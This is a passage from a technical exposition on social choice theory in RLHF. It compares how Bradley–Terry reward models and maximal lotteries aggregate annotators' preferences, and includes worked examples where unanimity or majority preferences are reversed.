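$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{y \ne y'} n(y \succ y')\;\ell\big(r_\theta(y') - r_\theta(y)\big),$$

where $n(y \succ y')$ is the number of annotators who prefer $y$ to $y'$, and $\ell$ is a nonnegative penalty that depends on the rejected response's reward minus the preferred one's. Setting $\ell(z) = \ln(1+e^z)$ gives Bradley–Terry. Their Theorem 3.1 covers every $\ell$ that falls below $\ell(0)$ somewhere and is either strictly convex, or convex and never decreasing. The hinge loss, $\max(0, 1+z)$, and the exponential loss, $e^z$, both qualify. The condition on $\ell(0)$ excludes losses that are already at their lowest when all responses have the same reward.

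For each of these losses, there are responses and annotators for which the fitted reward violates Pareto optimality. In the same example, the reward also violates pairwise majority consistency (PMC). PMC requires the reward to reproduce the majority's ranking whenever the majority preferences form a ranking that the reward model can express. A loss that counts reversed comparisons is not convex, so the theorem does not apply to it. Ge and colleagues found that minimising this count over linear rewards satisfies PMC but can still violate Pareto optimality.

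### Six responses and three annotators

Suppose two features describe the chatbot's answers about lending money to a brother, firmness of recommendation and warmth. As before, *a* recommends, *b* sets out both sides and *c* asks questions. Each has a slightly less firm variant, *a′*, *b′* or *c′*, and *c′* is also slightly warmer than *c*. The feature labels are only for illustration, but the answers' positions follow Ge and colleagues' construction.

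Three new annotators compare the answers. Two have the weight vector (1, 4), so they like firmness and like warmth four times as much. The third has (−1, 0), so this annotator dislikes firmness and is indifferent to warmth.

| Response | Features (firmness, warmth) | Score for the two annotators | Score for the third | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 6.0 | −2.0 | 0.93 |
| a′ | (1.9, 1) | 5.9 | −1.9 | 0.89 |
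| b | (1, 1) | 5.0 | −1.0 | 0.51 |
| b′ | (0.9, 1) | 4.9 | −0.9 | 0.47 |
| c′ | (−0.1, 0.05) | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.04 |
| c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two annotators rank the responses in the order of the table, and the third ranks them *c′*, *c*, *b′*, *b*, *a′*, *a*. All three agree on only one of the fifteen pairs, preferring *c′* to *c*. Minimising the Bradley–Terry loss numerically gives weights of about (0.422, 0.086), which put *c′* below *c* and at the bottom of the ranking. This violates Pareto optimality. It also violates PMC, because a linear reward with weights (1, 4) would have produced the majority ranking.

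The comparisons among *a*, *b* and *c* show where the weights come from. The annotators split two to one on all three pairs, so each ideal gap is again ln 2 (about 0.69), but the gap between *a* and *c* has to equal the other two gaps combined. In the best fit, the two shorter gaps both equal $t$, where $\sigma(t) + \sigma(2t) = 4/3$, which gives $t \approx 0.47$. Responses *a* and *b* are equally warm and differ by one unit of firmness, so the weight on firmness must be 0.47. Response *b* has one more unit of both firmness and warmth than *c*. Firmness accounts for the gap of 0.47 between them, so the weight on warmth is zero, even though two of the three annotators care most about warmth.

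Adding an exact copy of each response makes every comparison between different responses occur four times instead of once, which leaves the best weights unchanged. The copies are then moved slightly to the positions of *a′*, *b′* and *c′*. Ge and colleagues use a standard continuity theorem to prove that small movements change the best weights only slightly, so firmness keeps much more weight than warmth. Compared with *c*, *c′* loses 0.1 of firmness and gains only 0.05 of warmth, so it scores lower unless warmth has at least twice the weight of firmness.

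The unanimous vote for *c′* has only a small effect on the weights, because the influence of a comparison on $\theta$ is proportional to the difference between the two feature vectors, and *c* and *c′* are close together. The weights (0.22, 0.44) are about the best that give *c* and *c′* equal rewards. Compared with the fitted weights, they reduce the loss on that pair by 0.019 per annotator but increase the loss on the other fourteen pairs by 0.051. The total loss is therefore lowest at weights that give *c* a higher reward than *c′*, even though every annotator prefers *c′*.

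For Bradley–Terry, the argument works with any majority short of unanimity, not just two-thirds, because *b* always ends up halfway between *a* and *c* and the weight on warmth is zero before the copies move. Even with 99 of 100 annotators on one side, a small enough movement of the copies produces a reversal. For other losses, the midpoint may be only one of several best fits, so Ge and colleagues choose the size of the majority to suit the loss.

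Their published proof mistakenly gives the majority's vector as (1, 1). With that vector, *c′* would score −0.05 and rank below *c*, but the proof requires the opposite ranking. Nasipuri and colleagues note that the proof has an incorrect value of $\theta$ and that a corrected value establishes the theorem. In this example, any vector $(1, t)$ with $t$ greater than 2 works. The correction does not change the fitted reward, which depends only on the annotators' rankings.

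### Larger errors on responses that nobody compared

The weights that produce this reversal can make much larger errors when they score responses that no annotator has compared. The reversal itself may look harmless because *c* and *c′* are nearly identical and both are near the bottom.

A response with features (−2, 1) is very non-committal but warm. It differs from *c* in the same direction as *c′* does, but by twenty times as much. All three annotators give it a score of 2, so they all prefer it to *c*. Its fitted reward is −0.76, which is twenty times as far below that of *c* as the reward of *c′* is. By the formula for the KL-penalised optimum, at $\beta = 10$ this gap multiplies the base model's odds of *c* over the response they all prefer by about 2,000.

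The reversal can also happen at the top of the ranking. A response with features (1.8, 1.1) is a little less firm than *a* and a little warmer. The two annotators give it 6.2 against 6 for *a*, and the third gives it −1.8 against −2, so everyone prefers it. Yet its reward is 0.85, compared with 0.93 for *a*. If these were the available responses and there were no KL penalty, training would put all the probability on *a*, so the language model's output would fail ex post efficiency.

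The error occurs across a wide range of directions. All three annotators welcome any change that makes a response less firm, as long as warmth rises by more than a quarter as much as firmness falls. These changes cover a 76-degree wedge in the plane of the two features. The fitted reward rises only if warmth increases nearly five times as much as firmness falls, which leaves a wedge of about 11 degrees. The reward is wrong about the remaining 85% of the directions on which the annotators agree. Real reward models may err more or less often than this, because real pairs of responses are not spread evenly over all directions.

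Annotators seldom agree unanimously about real responses, especially when there are many annotators. Halpern and colleagues concede this, but argue that a method that violates unanimity ignores the strongest possible sign of consensus and fails a standard that every ordinary voting rule meets. Alexandros Hollender and Sonja Kraiczy, in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, think respecting unanimity matters more when the annotators are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Two or three principles often agree. The six-response example needs only two points of view, one with twice the weight of the other, so a reward model trained on principles could score one response above another even though it is both less helpful and more toxic.

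### A limited budget for reward gaps

A unanimous pair has no finite best gap, so if the weights could grow indefinitely, even *c* and *c′* would eventually be far apart. Hollender and Kraiczy use an example with only one annotator to explain what prevents this.

In one case of the paper's general example, the annotator has the vector (0.5, 1) and the responses are *f* = (1, 0), *g* = (0, 0) and *h* = (−0.1, 0.1). The annotator's scores for them are 0.5, 0 and 0.05, so the ranking is *f*, *h*, *g*. If the weights are unlimited, scaling up the annotator's vector brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero while keeping every pair in the right order.

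Suppose instead that the weight vector must have length 1. The best vector is about (0.998, 0.055), which gives *h* a reward of −0.09 and ranks it below *g*, although the only annotator prefers *h*. Because the length is fixed, more weight on one feature leaves less for the other. Putting almost all the weight on the first feature separates *f* widely from both *g* and *h*, while putting it on the second would separate *h* from *g* by at most 0.1, which hardly reduces the loss.

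Disagreement has a similar effect without any explicit limit. If annotators disagree about a pair, the loss penalises a large reward gap in either direction. When the disputed comparisons cover all directions in feature space, the weights cannot grow indefinitely in any of them. Comparisons that are numerous, or that involve very different responses, then have the most influence on the weights. This is why disagreement about *a*, *b* and *c* can reverse the model's ranking of a pair on which all annotators agree.

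When responses are points in the plane, the failure needs at least four of them. With three that do not lie on a line, a linear reward can produce any differences in reward between them, so requiring the reward to be linear has no effect, and the best fit respects unanimity whenever it is finite. Hollender and Kraiczy show that adding a copy of one of the three responses is enough to bring the failure back.

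A restricted model can also fail when everyone has the same values. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model. Three responses have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and a Bradley–Terry model with those rewards generates unlimited comparisons. The language model has one adjustable parameter $\theta$ and gives the responses with probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. If most of the comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO increases $\theta$ to make the first more likely than the third. This makes the second response, the best of the three, less likely, and the model's expected reward falls below that of the base model.

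The cause is partly different from that in Ge and colleagues' example. The one-parameter model always places the third response between the other two, so it cannot express the true order, whereas the linear reward could have ranked *c′* above *c*. The DPO example also depends on very uneven numbers of comparisons, while the six-response example has the same number for every pair. In both examples, adjusting one comparison changes the scores of other responses, so a method that minimises total loss may get an important comparison wrong to fit others better.

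### Polynomials and small neural networks

The trouble comes from restricting the reward, but a more flexible model can still fail. Hollender and Kraiczy kept the annotators linear and allowed the reward to be any polynomial in the features up to a fixed degree $d$. For every $d$, they constructed a set of responses, using only two features and three annotators, for which the best-fitting polynomial violates both Pareto optimality and PMC. The result holds for losses that are strictly convex, bounded below and differentiable, with a positive slope at zero, including the Bradley–Terry loss.

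Two of the three annotators want as much as possible of the first feature, $x$, and care about nothing else. The third cares only about the second feature, $y$, and wants more of it. One response has both features equal to zero. Most of the other responses lie on parallel lines along which each extra unit of $x$ comes with a loss of two units of $y$. Along such a line, each extra unit of $x$ lowers the reward $-x-y$ by one, but the accompanying loss of $y$ raises it by two. The reward therefore increases with $x$ and ranks the responses on each line as the majority does.

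Hollender and Kraiczy choose the positions so that $-x-y$ gives these responses exactly the rewards that a free-score model would. They place $d+1$ responses on each of $d$ lines so that no other polynomial of degree $d$ matches those rewards. The best fit therefore penalises both features, although each annotator likes one of them and nobody dislikes either. Then they add a response with slightly more of both features than the response at zero. All three annotators prefer the new response, but the fitted reward ranks it lower. As with *c* and *c′*, the added response changes the fit only slightly if it is close enough to the original.

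This construction uses $d(d+1)+2$ responses, which is 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. If the set of responses stays fixed while the degree rises, the problem eventually disappears, because a polynomial of high enough degree can give each response its own score, and a Bradley–Terry model with free scores respects unanimity. But by the theorem, for any fixed degree there is some set of responses on which a unanimous preference can be reversed. Fixing the degree first is the relevant case for language models, because they can produce far more responses than any reward model has parameters.

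Hollender and Kraiczy's second result concerns neural networks with one hidden layer of $d$ units. Each unit is a ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise:

$$f(x,y) = \beta + \sum_{i=1}^{d} \alpha_i \max(0,\; a_i x + b_i y + \eta_i).$$

For every width $d$ of at least 2, there is a limit $W$ such that networks with all parameters between $-W$ and $W$ can violate Pareto optimality when fitted as well as possible. Again, two features and three annotators suffice. Unlike the polynomial theorem, this one does not cover PMC.

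Such a network divides the plane into at most $1 + d + d(d-1)/2$ regions and is linear within each. In their proof, Hollender and Kraiczy put three times that many responses in each of $d$ strips of the plane, so at least three responses from the same strip must share a region. A linear function's values at three points that do not lie on a line determine the function. They use this to show that every best-fitting network must slope downwards in both features near one particular response. A nearby response with slightly more of both features then gets a lower reward, although all the annotators prefer it.

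The theorem does not show that a wide network, such as a large reward model, would fail on a dataset of realistic size. The number of responses in its construction grows with the cube of the width, from 27 for a width of 2 to 1,683 for a width of 10 and more than 100 billion for a width of 4,096. Smaller examples may exist, but the theorem does not provide them. It also describes the exact minimum of the loss, while training usually stops short of that minimum. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the result extends to deeper networks and to transformers, the type of network behind current language models, provided the architecture is fixed and the parameters are bounded. Nobody has proved this extension, which would bring the result much closer to practice.

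### When labels record only the majority

Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent alignment projects collect several votes on a pair and keep only the majority's choice, treating the minority votes as noise. This would solve the problem in the six-response example, because all fifteen labels would agree with the annotators whose vector is (1, 4). A large enough multiple of that vector would put every pair in the right order and bring the loss close to zero.

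Ge and colleagues prove that fitting a linear reward to majority labels always satisfies PMC if the loss never decreases and falls below $\ell(0)$ somewhere. But their Theorem 3.7 shows that every rule that produces a linear reward from the majority directions alone violates Pareto optimality for some profile. This holds for any loss, and even for rules that do not use one.

The proof uses five annotators and nine responses, each with four features. Response *s* has the value 1/5 for every feature. Four responses, $e_1$ to $e_4$, each have the value 1 for one feature and 0 for the rest, and four more, $-e_1$ to $-e_4$, have −1 in place of 1. A majority of annotators prefers *s* to each of the other eight responses, so *s* is the Condorcet winner.

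No linear reward can put *s* first. The reward of *s* is one fifth of the sum of the four weights, so it is at most four fifths of the largest absolute weight. One of the other eight responses has a reward equal to that largest absolute weight, so it scores above *s*.

Ge and colleagues then give profiles that all have the same majority preference on every pair. In each profile, every annotator ranks one of $e_1$ to $e_4$ first, *s* second, and the four negative responses last. The profiles differ in which responses come first.

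| Response never ranked first | First choices of the five annotators |
|---|---|
| $e_1$ | $e_2$, $e_3$, $e_3$, $e_4$, $e_4$ |
| $e_2$ | $e_1$, $e_1$, $e_3$, $e_3$, $e_4$ |
| $e_3$ | $e_1$, $e_1$, $e_2$, $e_2$, $e_4$ |
| $e_4$ | $e_1$, $e_1$, $e_2$, $e_2$, $e_3$ |

Suppose the rule's reward puts $e_1$ above *s*. In the first row's profile, nobody ranks $e_1$ first and everyone ranks *s* second, so all five annotators prefer *s* to $e_1$. The same argument applies to $e_2$, $e_3$ and $e_4$ in the other rows. If the reward puts a negative response above *s*, it contradicts all five annotators in every profile. A rule that uses only majority directions must return the same reward for all four profiles, so it violates Pareto optimality in at least one of them.

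Majority labels alone do not cause the failure. When any ranking is possible, Copeland's rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win, uses the same information and satisfies Pareto optimality. It would put *s* first. The linear reward cannot, and the labels do not show which other response it could put first without contradicting a unanimous preference, because a vote of five to none produces the same label as a vote of three to two. Whichever response gets the highest reward, there is a profile with the same labels in which all five annotators prefer *s*. Keeping the vote counts would distinguish these profiles, but a linear Bradley–Terry model fitted to the counts is still subject to Theorem 3.1.

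## The case for Bradley–Terry: with free scores it respects unanimity

The reversals in the previous examples happened because responses shared parameters. Suppose instead that each response has its own reward and all responses face the same mix of rivals. Then a derivative is enough to show that if every annotator prefers one response to another, a Bradley–Terry fit never ranks the preferred response lower.

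### Predicted wins equal actual wins

Suppose developers build each comparison by drawing two responses independently from a distribution $D$ that gives every response some probability. Let $P(y \succ z)$ be the share of annotators who prefer $y$ to $z$, counted as 1/2 when $y$ and $z$ are the same response. The Borda score of $y$ is its win rate against a random rival:

$$B(y) = \sum_z D(z)\,P(y \succ z).$$

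With unlimited comparisons, the Bradley–Terry loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\sum_{y,\,z} D(y)\,D(z)\,P(y \succ z)\,\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big).$$

With free scores, developers can adjust $r(y)$ while leaving every other reward alone. The derivative of the loss is then

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial r(y)} = D(y)\sum_z D(z)\Big[\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) - P(y \succ z)\Big].$$

At the minimum this is zero for every response, so

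$$\sum_z D(z)\,\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) = B(y).$$

The left side is the win rate the fitted model predicts for $y$, and the right side is the actual win rate. Let $f(t) = \sum_z D(z)\,\sigma(t - r(z))$, which increases with $t$ and is the same function for all responses. Since $B(y) = f(r(y))$, a response has a higher reward exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equality of predicted and actual wins to Ernst Zermelo and say that Bradley and Terry rediscovered it. Those early versions assumed that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, but the proof above does not. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved the result for RLHF with uniformly drawn pairs.

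The best rewards are finite unless the responses can be split into two groups so that every annotator prefers everything in one group to everything in the other. To cover that case, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell add a small penalty on the squares of the rewards. The penalty adds a multiple of $r(y)$ to the left side of the equation, and this term also increases with the reward, so the ranking is still the Borda ranking.

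### Why unanimity follows

Suppose every annotator prefers $y$ to $y'$. Any annotator who prefers $y'$ to some third response also prefers $y$ to it, so $y$ does at least as well as $y'$ against every third response. Since $y$ also wins every comparison with $y'$, its Borda score is strictly higher, and so is its reward.

In the money-lending example, Ana, Bob and Carla all ranked *d*, the rambling version of *a*, directly below *a*. If we fit free scores and compare every pair equally often, we get these rewards.

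| Response | Win rate against the other three | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| a | 2/3 | 0.53 |
| c | 5/9 | 0.17 |
| b | 4/9 | −0.17 |
| d | 1/3 | −0.53 |

The majority cycle among *a*, *b* and *c* remains, so no set of rewards can match all the vote shares. The fit is less accurate as a result, but it still orders the unanimous pair correctly. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) distinguishes error caused by limited features from error caused by cycles. Richer features let a reward model distinguish more responses, which brings it closer to free scores, but they also expose more cycles that no reward can fit. In the paper's experiments, total error was often lowest at an intermediate number of features. That error measures how well a reward predicts vote shares, and a reward can predict them imperfectly while ordering every unanimous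 pair correctly.

The argument requires each annotator to have a consistent ranking. If every annotator preferred *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a*, the best fit would give all three the same reward, and any other set of rewards would reverse at least one unanimous preference. Maximal lotteries remain PC-efficient even when preferences are cyclic like this.

Training with a KL penalty preserves the ordering in a weaker form. Halpern and colleagues point out that, at the exact optimum, the ratio $\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{base}}(y)$ is higher for responses with higher Borda scores. Training therefore always raises the odds of *a* over *d*, but if the base model strongly favours *d*, the trained model may still produce *d* more often.

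### The top response is also efficient

Without a KL penalty, training puts all probability on the response with the highest reward, which is the Borda winner. This output is SD-efficient. To see why, let $u_i(y)$ be the probability that annotator $i$ prefers $y$ to a response drawn from $D$, again counting a draw of $y$ itself as one half. If the annotator prefers $y$ to $y'$, then $u_i(y) > u_i(y')$, so $u_i$ is a utility function that fits the annotator's ranking. The average of these utilities over $n$ annotators is the Borda score:

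$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i(y) = B(y).$$

Always choosing the Borda winner therefore maximises average expected utility for these utility functions, so it is SD-efficient by the welfare theorem. If $D$ is not uniform, the utility gaps between adjacent places in a ranking are unequal but still positive, so the argument still holds.

SD-efficiency therefore does not separate maximal lotteries from an ideal Bradley–Terry fit, although PC-efficiency does. Consider three annotators and six responses.

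| Annotator | Ranking from best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, e, f, g, c |
| 2 | c, b, e, f, g, a |
| 3 | a, c, b, e, f, g |

With every pair compared once by each annotator, *b* wins 11 of its 15 comparisons, *a* wins 10 and *c* wins 9, so *b* is the Borda winner. Under PC, an even chance of *a* or *c* is better than *b* for annotator 3 and equally good for the other two. Always answering *b* is therefore not PC-efficient. This comparison again depends on PC, since many people in the position of annotators 1 and 2 would refuse to trade their second choice for an even chance of their best or worst.

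Bradley–Terry rewards also reflect how evenly annotators divide. If three of five annotators prefer one response to another, the maximal lottery always gives the majority's choice. Under Bradley–Terry, the fitted reward gap is ln 1.5, so with an even base model and $\beta = 1$ the trained model gives the two responses 60% and 40% of the time. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) calls this preference matching and describes it as fairer to the minority. The paper shows that a distribution can match the split on every pair only if the preferences fit a Bradley–Terry model. The match also depends on the penalty. At $\beta = 10$, the trained model gives the majority's choice about 98% of the time.

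### When responses face different rivals

The Borda theorem requires $f$ to be the same function for every response. If two responses are compared against different sets of responses, the fit still matches each response's total wins, but those totals are no longer comparable. The following example has four new responses and a population with three kinds of annotator.

| Share of annotators | Ranking from best to worst |
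|---|---|
| 50% | c, a, b, d |
| 40% | a, b, d, c |
| 10% | a, d, b, c |

Everyone prefers *a* to *b*. Suppose developers collect these comparisons, with results that match the population's preferences.

| Pair | Comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| a and c | 100 | 50 wins each |
| c and d | 100 | 50 wins each |
| b and d | 100 | b wins 90 |
| a and b | 1 | a wins |

If *d* has a reward of 0, the best fit gives *c* about 0.04, *a* about 0.07 and *b* about 2.10. So *b* scores 2.03 above *a*, although every annotator prefers *a* and *a* won their only direct comparison. If the same annotators had compared every pair equally often, *a* would have scored about 1.4 above *b*.

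The error comes from *c*, which half the annotators rank first and the other half last. It ties with both *a* and *d*, and the Bradley–Terry model implies that two responses that tie with a third are equally good. Every annotator prefers *a* to *d*, but nobody compared the two. One direct win for *a* over *b* has little effect against 300 other comparisons. It would take about 28 direct comparisons, all won by *a*, to make their rewards equal.

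Nash learning would also have trouble with these data. A maximal lottery depends on the margins for all six pairs, but the data include no comparisons of *a* with *d* or *b* with *c*. The preference model's margins for those pairs would be guesses, and the efficiency proof assumes they are correct.

How serious this is depends on how developers choose pairs. In the standard pipeline that Xiao and colleagues describe, both responses to a prompt come from the same fine-tuned model, so every response is compared against the same distribution of alternatives. The condition could fail if developers pooled comparisons from several versions of a model and stronger responses were compared mostly with stronger alternatives. Sampling from one model balances the comparisons only on average, and with few comparisons per prompt, some responses will be compared with weaker alternatives than others.

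### Unanimity without a common distribution of rivals

A different proof allows more varied data. Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia (2020), in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, consider two responses *a* and *b* in a pool of comparisons and impose two conditions:

- *a* beats *b* more often than *b* beats *a*.
- Against every third response, *a* has more wins than *b* and fewer losses.

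If a best fit exists, it then gives *a* at least as high a reward as *b*. If it gave *b* the higher reward, swapping the two rewards would make the data more likely, because *a* has more wins and fewer losses than *b*. The original rewards would therefore not be the best fit.

The proof requires only that the predicted probability of winning rise with the reward gap, so it also covers the Thurstone–Mosteller model, which replaces the logistic function with a normal distribution. Some rivals can appear much more often than others, provided that *a* and *b* each meet any given rival a similar number of times. The unbalanced example violates this condition because *b* beat *d* 90 times and *a* never met *d*.

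The conditions as stated exclude some unanimous pairs. For example, Ana, Bob and Carla's *a* and *d* have equal records against *b* and *c*, so *a* does not have strictly more wins. The same exchange of rewards still works if *a* does at least as well as *d* against each third response, because *a*'s direct wins over *d* are enough to make the data strictly more likely after the exchange.

Noothigattu and colleagues reject a seemingly simpler definition, which would require *a* to score at least as high as *b* whenever *a* won all of their recorded comparisons. Their counterexample is a small dataset in which *a* beats *b* 100 times, *b* beats *c* once and *c* beats *a* once. The definition would force all three rewards to be equal, even though 100 comparisons favour *a* over *b*. The Bradley–Terry fit instead puts *a* about 4.7 above *b*, with *c* halfway between, which contradicts both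 single comparisons. Unanimity in a few recorded comparisons is much weaker evidence than unanimity in a population.

Noothigattu and colleagues also proved that Bradley–Terry with free scores is *monotonic*. Adding a comparison that *b* wins against *c* never lowers the reward of *b*, or raises the reward of *c*, relative to any other response. Maximal lotteries lack this property. In the earlier example of a profitable misreport, one annotator's switch from *c* over *b* to *b* over *c* cut the probability of *b* from 1/3 to 1/5. In the free-score Bradley–Terry fit, the same switch raises *b* from a tie to first place, 0.27 above *a*. This gives developers a reason to prefer the reward model if they want additional support for a response to count in its favour.

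### Annotators as noisy readers of one truth

The older justification for Bradley–Terry is statistical. In the eighteenth century, the Marquis de Condorcet treated each vote as a noisy estimate of a correct ranking and proposed choosing the ranking that makes the observed votes most likely. *Random Utility Theory for Social Choice* (2012) notes that his model used the same error probability for every pair, however far apart the options were. Random utility models correct this by giving each option a true utility, which each voter perceives with random error. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, the result is the Bradley–Terry model.

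Suppose that annotators perceive a common reward $r^*$ in this way. For each pair, the loss is lowest when the predicted share equals the true share, and $r^*$ achieves this for every pair. With enough data, developers recover $r^*$ whichever pairs they choose, provided the comparisons link all the responses. The unbalanced example could not occur, because no single reward fits its vote shares.

Restricting the reward does no harm either, if the restricted model can express $r^*$ and the comparisons are varied enough to determine it. In the linear example where the fitted reward reversed a unanimous preference, the annotators had two different sets of values, and no single reward could explain both.

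When there is a common truth, the response with the highest $r^*$ also beats every other response more than half the time, so without a KL penalty, Nash learning would select the same response as RLHF. The reward model needs much less information to find it, because 100 responses have 99 independent reward differences but 4,950 pairwise win rates. This helps with tasks such as checking whether a summary is accurate, where annotators are trying to judge the same thing.

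This defence also holds for some differences in taste. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell suppose that each annotator's utility for a response is the population average plus a personal deviation. If the deviations are independent and identically distributed across responses, and their distribution meets a mild condition, free-score Bradley–Terry ranks responses by average utility. The deviations need not follow the Gumbel distribution, and they can even represent real preferences, as long as no response is more divisive than another.

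That condition is easily violated. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose answers can include information about Pell Grants, which are US grants for low-income students. These students benefit greatly from the information, while the high-income majority finds it slightly inconvenient. Including it gives higher average utility, but most comparisons favor answers without it, so the reward model learns to score those answers higher. A maximal lottery would also leave the information out, since with two options it follows the majority.

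No other way of processing the same comparisons can solve this problem in general. In their proof, half of one population gains 3 from getting one response instead of another and the other half loses 1, for an average gain of 1. In a second population, half gains 1 and half loses 3, for an average loss of 1. Both populations split evenly when they compare the two responses, so a method that uses only the comparisons must give the same answer for both and be wrong about at least one. Approximate success is still possible. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues defend RLHF with clipped rewards in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* as a decent way to pursue average utility when users disagree.

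Noothigattu and colleagues discuss a project in which online workers decided which of two patients should receive a kidney. The researchers fitted a single Bradley–Terry model to the pooled moral judgments and used the resulting ranking to help set priorities in a kidney exchange algorithm. Noothigattu and colleagues call the pooling a leap of faith because the model describes one decision-maker with imprecise perceptions. Their results on unanimity and monotonicity are somewhat reassuring because they hold even if no common truth exists.

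### One annotator per comparison

These results all concern known vote shares or a large pool of comparisons. Xiao and colleagues observe that in practice, usually at most one annotator judges each pair. If every pair has exactly one label, a free-score fit ranks responses by how many pairs they win. When the labels form a consistent ranking, the fit reproduces it, and when one response wins all its comparisons, the fit ranks it first. Xiao and colleagues conclude that RLHF satisfies PMC and always selects a Condorcet winner under these conditions, and offer this as an explanation for its practical success.

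However, the "majority" for each pair in this theorem is a single annotator. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer a certain response to each of ten rivals, and a different, randomly chosen annotator judges each pair. The response has only a 0.6% chance of winning all ten comparisons. The theorem shows that the reward agrees with the labels, which may not agree with the population. Xiao and colleagues describe the good behaviour as largely incidental, a result of the cost of collecting more than one label per pair.

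When each pair gets only one label, the fit can even reverse a preference that the whole population shares. In the example of Ana, Bob and Carla, all three prefer response *a* to *d*, so *a* always wins that comparison, even if one of the three is chosen at random to judge each pair. But different people may judge *a* and *d* against *b* and *c*. With probability 4/81, about 5%, *a* loses to both *b* and *c* while *d* beats both, and the fit ranks *d* above *a*. With probability 20/81, *a* and *d* tie.

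A reversal is more likely when there are more rivals. Suppose *a* always beats *d*, and each has an even chance against each of 100 other responses. Then *d* finishes with more wins about 42% of the time, because its one certain loss is small compared with the random variation in the other comparisons.

Maximal lotteries are vulnerable to the same sampling error. Suppose *a* beats *d*, *d* beats *b* and *c*, *b* and *c* beat *a*, and *b* beats *c*. The maximal lottery for these labels gives *a*, *b* and *d* one third each, so the model would produce *d* a third of the time even though all three annotators prefer *a* to *d*. Collecting several labels per pair would make such errors rarer under either method.

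## Should the majority prevail? Where the two methods choose differently

More labels reduce sampling error, and giving each response its own score prevents the reversals that shared parameters cause. Even then, a Bradley–Terry reward and a maximal lottery can favour different responses, because the reward depends on average win rates and the lottery on head-to-head margins. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, note that training a reward model commits developers to one way of combining preferences, even if they mean to stay neutral.

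### A majority's favourite can lose

Maura-Rivero and colleagues give an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red over green over blue, and three rank blue over red over green. Blue beats each of the other colours by three to two, so the maximal lottery always gives blue. But if everyone compares every pair once, red wins seven comparisons, blue six and green two. The fitted rewards follow that order, by the Borda theorem. Red's reward is 0.31 higher than blue's, so the model predicts that 58% of people prefer red to blue, when only 40% do.

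The reward therefore violates *majority consistency*, which requires that a response rank first overall if more than half of the annotators rank it first. It also violates the stronger *Condorcet consistency*, which requires that any Condorcet winner rank first overall.

Red scores higher than blue only because the comparisons include green, although nobody ranks green first and everyone prefers red to it. Without green, blue would win by three to two and score 0.41 above red. Including green raises red's score relative to blue's because red beats green five to nothing, while blue beats it only three to two. If developers draw the responses for each comparison independently, red scores above blue whenever green makes up more than a fifth of the draws. With $\beta = 10$ and a base model equally likely to answer red or blue, the trained model would favour blue by 58 to 1 if green never appeared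 in the comparisons, and red by 21 to 1 if all three colours appeared equally often.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues call green an irrelevant alternative and argue that it should not affect the choice between red and blue. A defender of the Borda count can reply that green is relevant because where people rank it is evidence of how much they care about that choice. Two people place green between red and blue, which suggests that getting blue would disappoint them considerably. The other three rank red directly below blue. Red gives more total utility if each of the two loses more than 1.5 times as much from getting blue as each of the three loses from getting red. Under Borda scores, each of the two loses twice as much, because they drop two places and the three drop one.

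That is weak evidence about anyone's feelings, and it depends on which other responses developers happened to include. But a majority vote ignores strength of preference, so it would choose blue even if two people found blue intolerable and the other three barely noticed the difference. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broad acceptability, and red fits that description because it is nobody's last choice.

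Maximal lotteries are not completely independent of third options either. Adding a response leaves the lottery unchanged if the lottery beats the new response, as blue beats green. But if we remove *c* from Ana, Bob and Carla's cycle, the lottery changes from choosing *a* and *b* with equal probability to always choosing *a*, although nobody's preference between those two has changed. Maura-Rivero and colleagues claim independence for maximal lotteries only in a probabilistic sense.

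A free-score reward model also picks blue if developers train it on majority labels, because it then follows Copeland's rule, which always ranks a Condorcet winner first. Xiao and colleagues recommend majority labels as a minimal change to the training objective.

### Training a language model on three colours

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested these predictions with Gemma 2 2B, a small pretrained language model without instruction tuning. The only prompt asked for a favourite colour. Each dataset contained 2,048 comparisons. For each comparison, they drew two colours and a simulated person at random and recorded which colour that person preferred. They trained one copy of Gemma as a reward model, then used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, to train a second copy to maximise that reward. They trained a third copy with self-play preference optimization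 (SPO), a relative of NLHF that also aims at a maximal lottery.

| Simulated preferences | Reward model and PPO | SPO |
|---|---|---|
| Two people: red, green, blue; three people: blue, red, green | Nearly always red | Nearly always blue |
| The same people, without green | Nearly always blue | Nearly always blue |
| Three people whose preferences form a cycle | Always green | Each colour about a third of the time |

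The collapse to green is the kind of arbitrary outcome that Maura-Rivero and colleagues had predicted for cycles.

These results match the theory closely, but the task was very easy. It had three one-word answers and nearly 700 comparisons for each pair when all three colours were available, so both methods had good estimates of every vote share. Real responses are long and varied, and annotators compare only a tiny fraction of the possible pairs. The experiment is evidence that the two algorithms reach different targets, but it is weaker evidence that either target suits real annotators.

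### A compromise that nobody ranks first

In the colour example, red and blue are each somebody's favourite, so always giving either one is PC-efficient and the methods do not differ in efficiency. They do differ in the next example, where three annotators rank seven responses.

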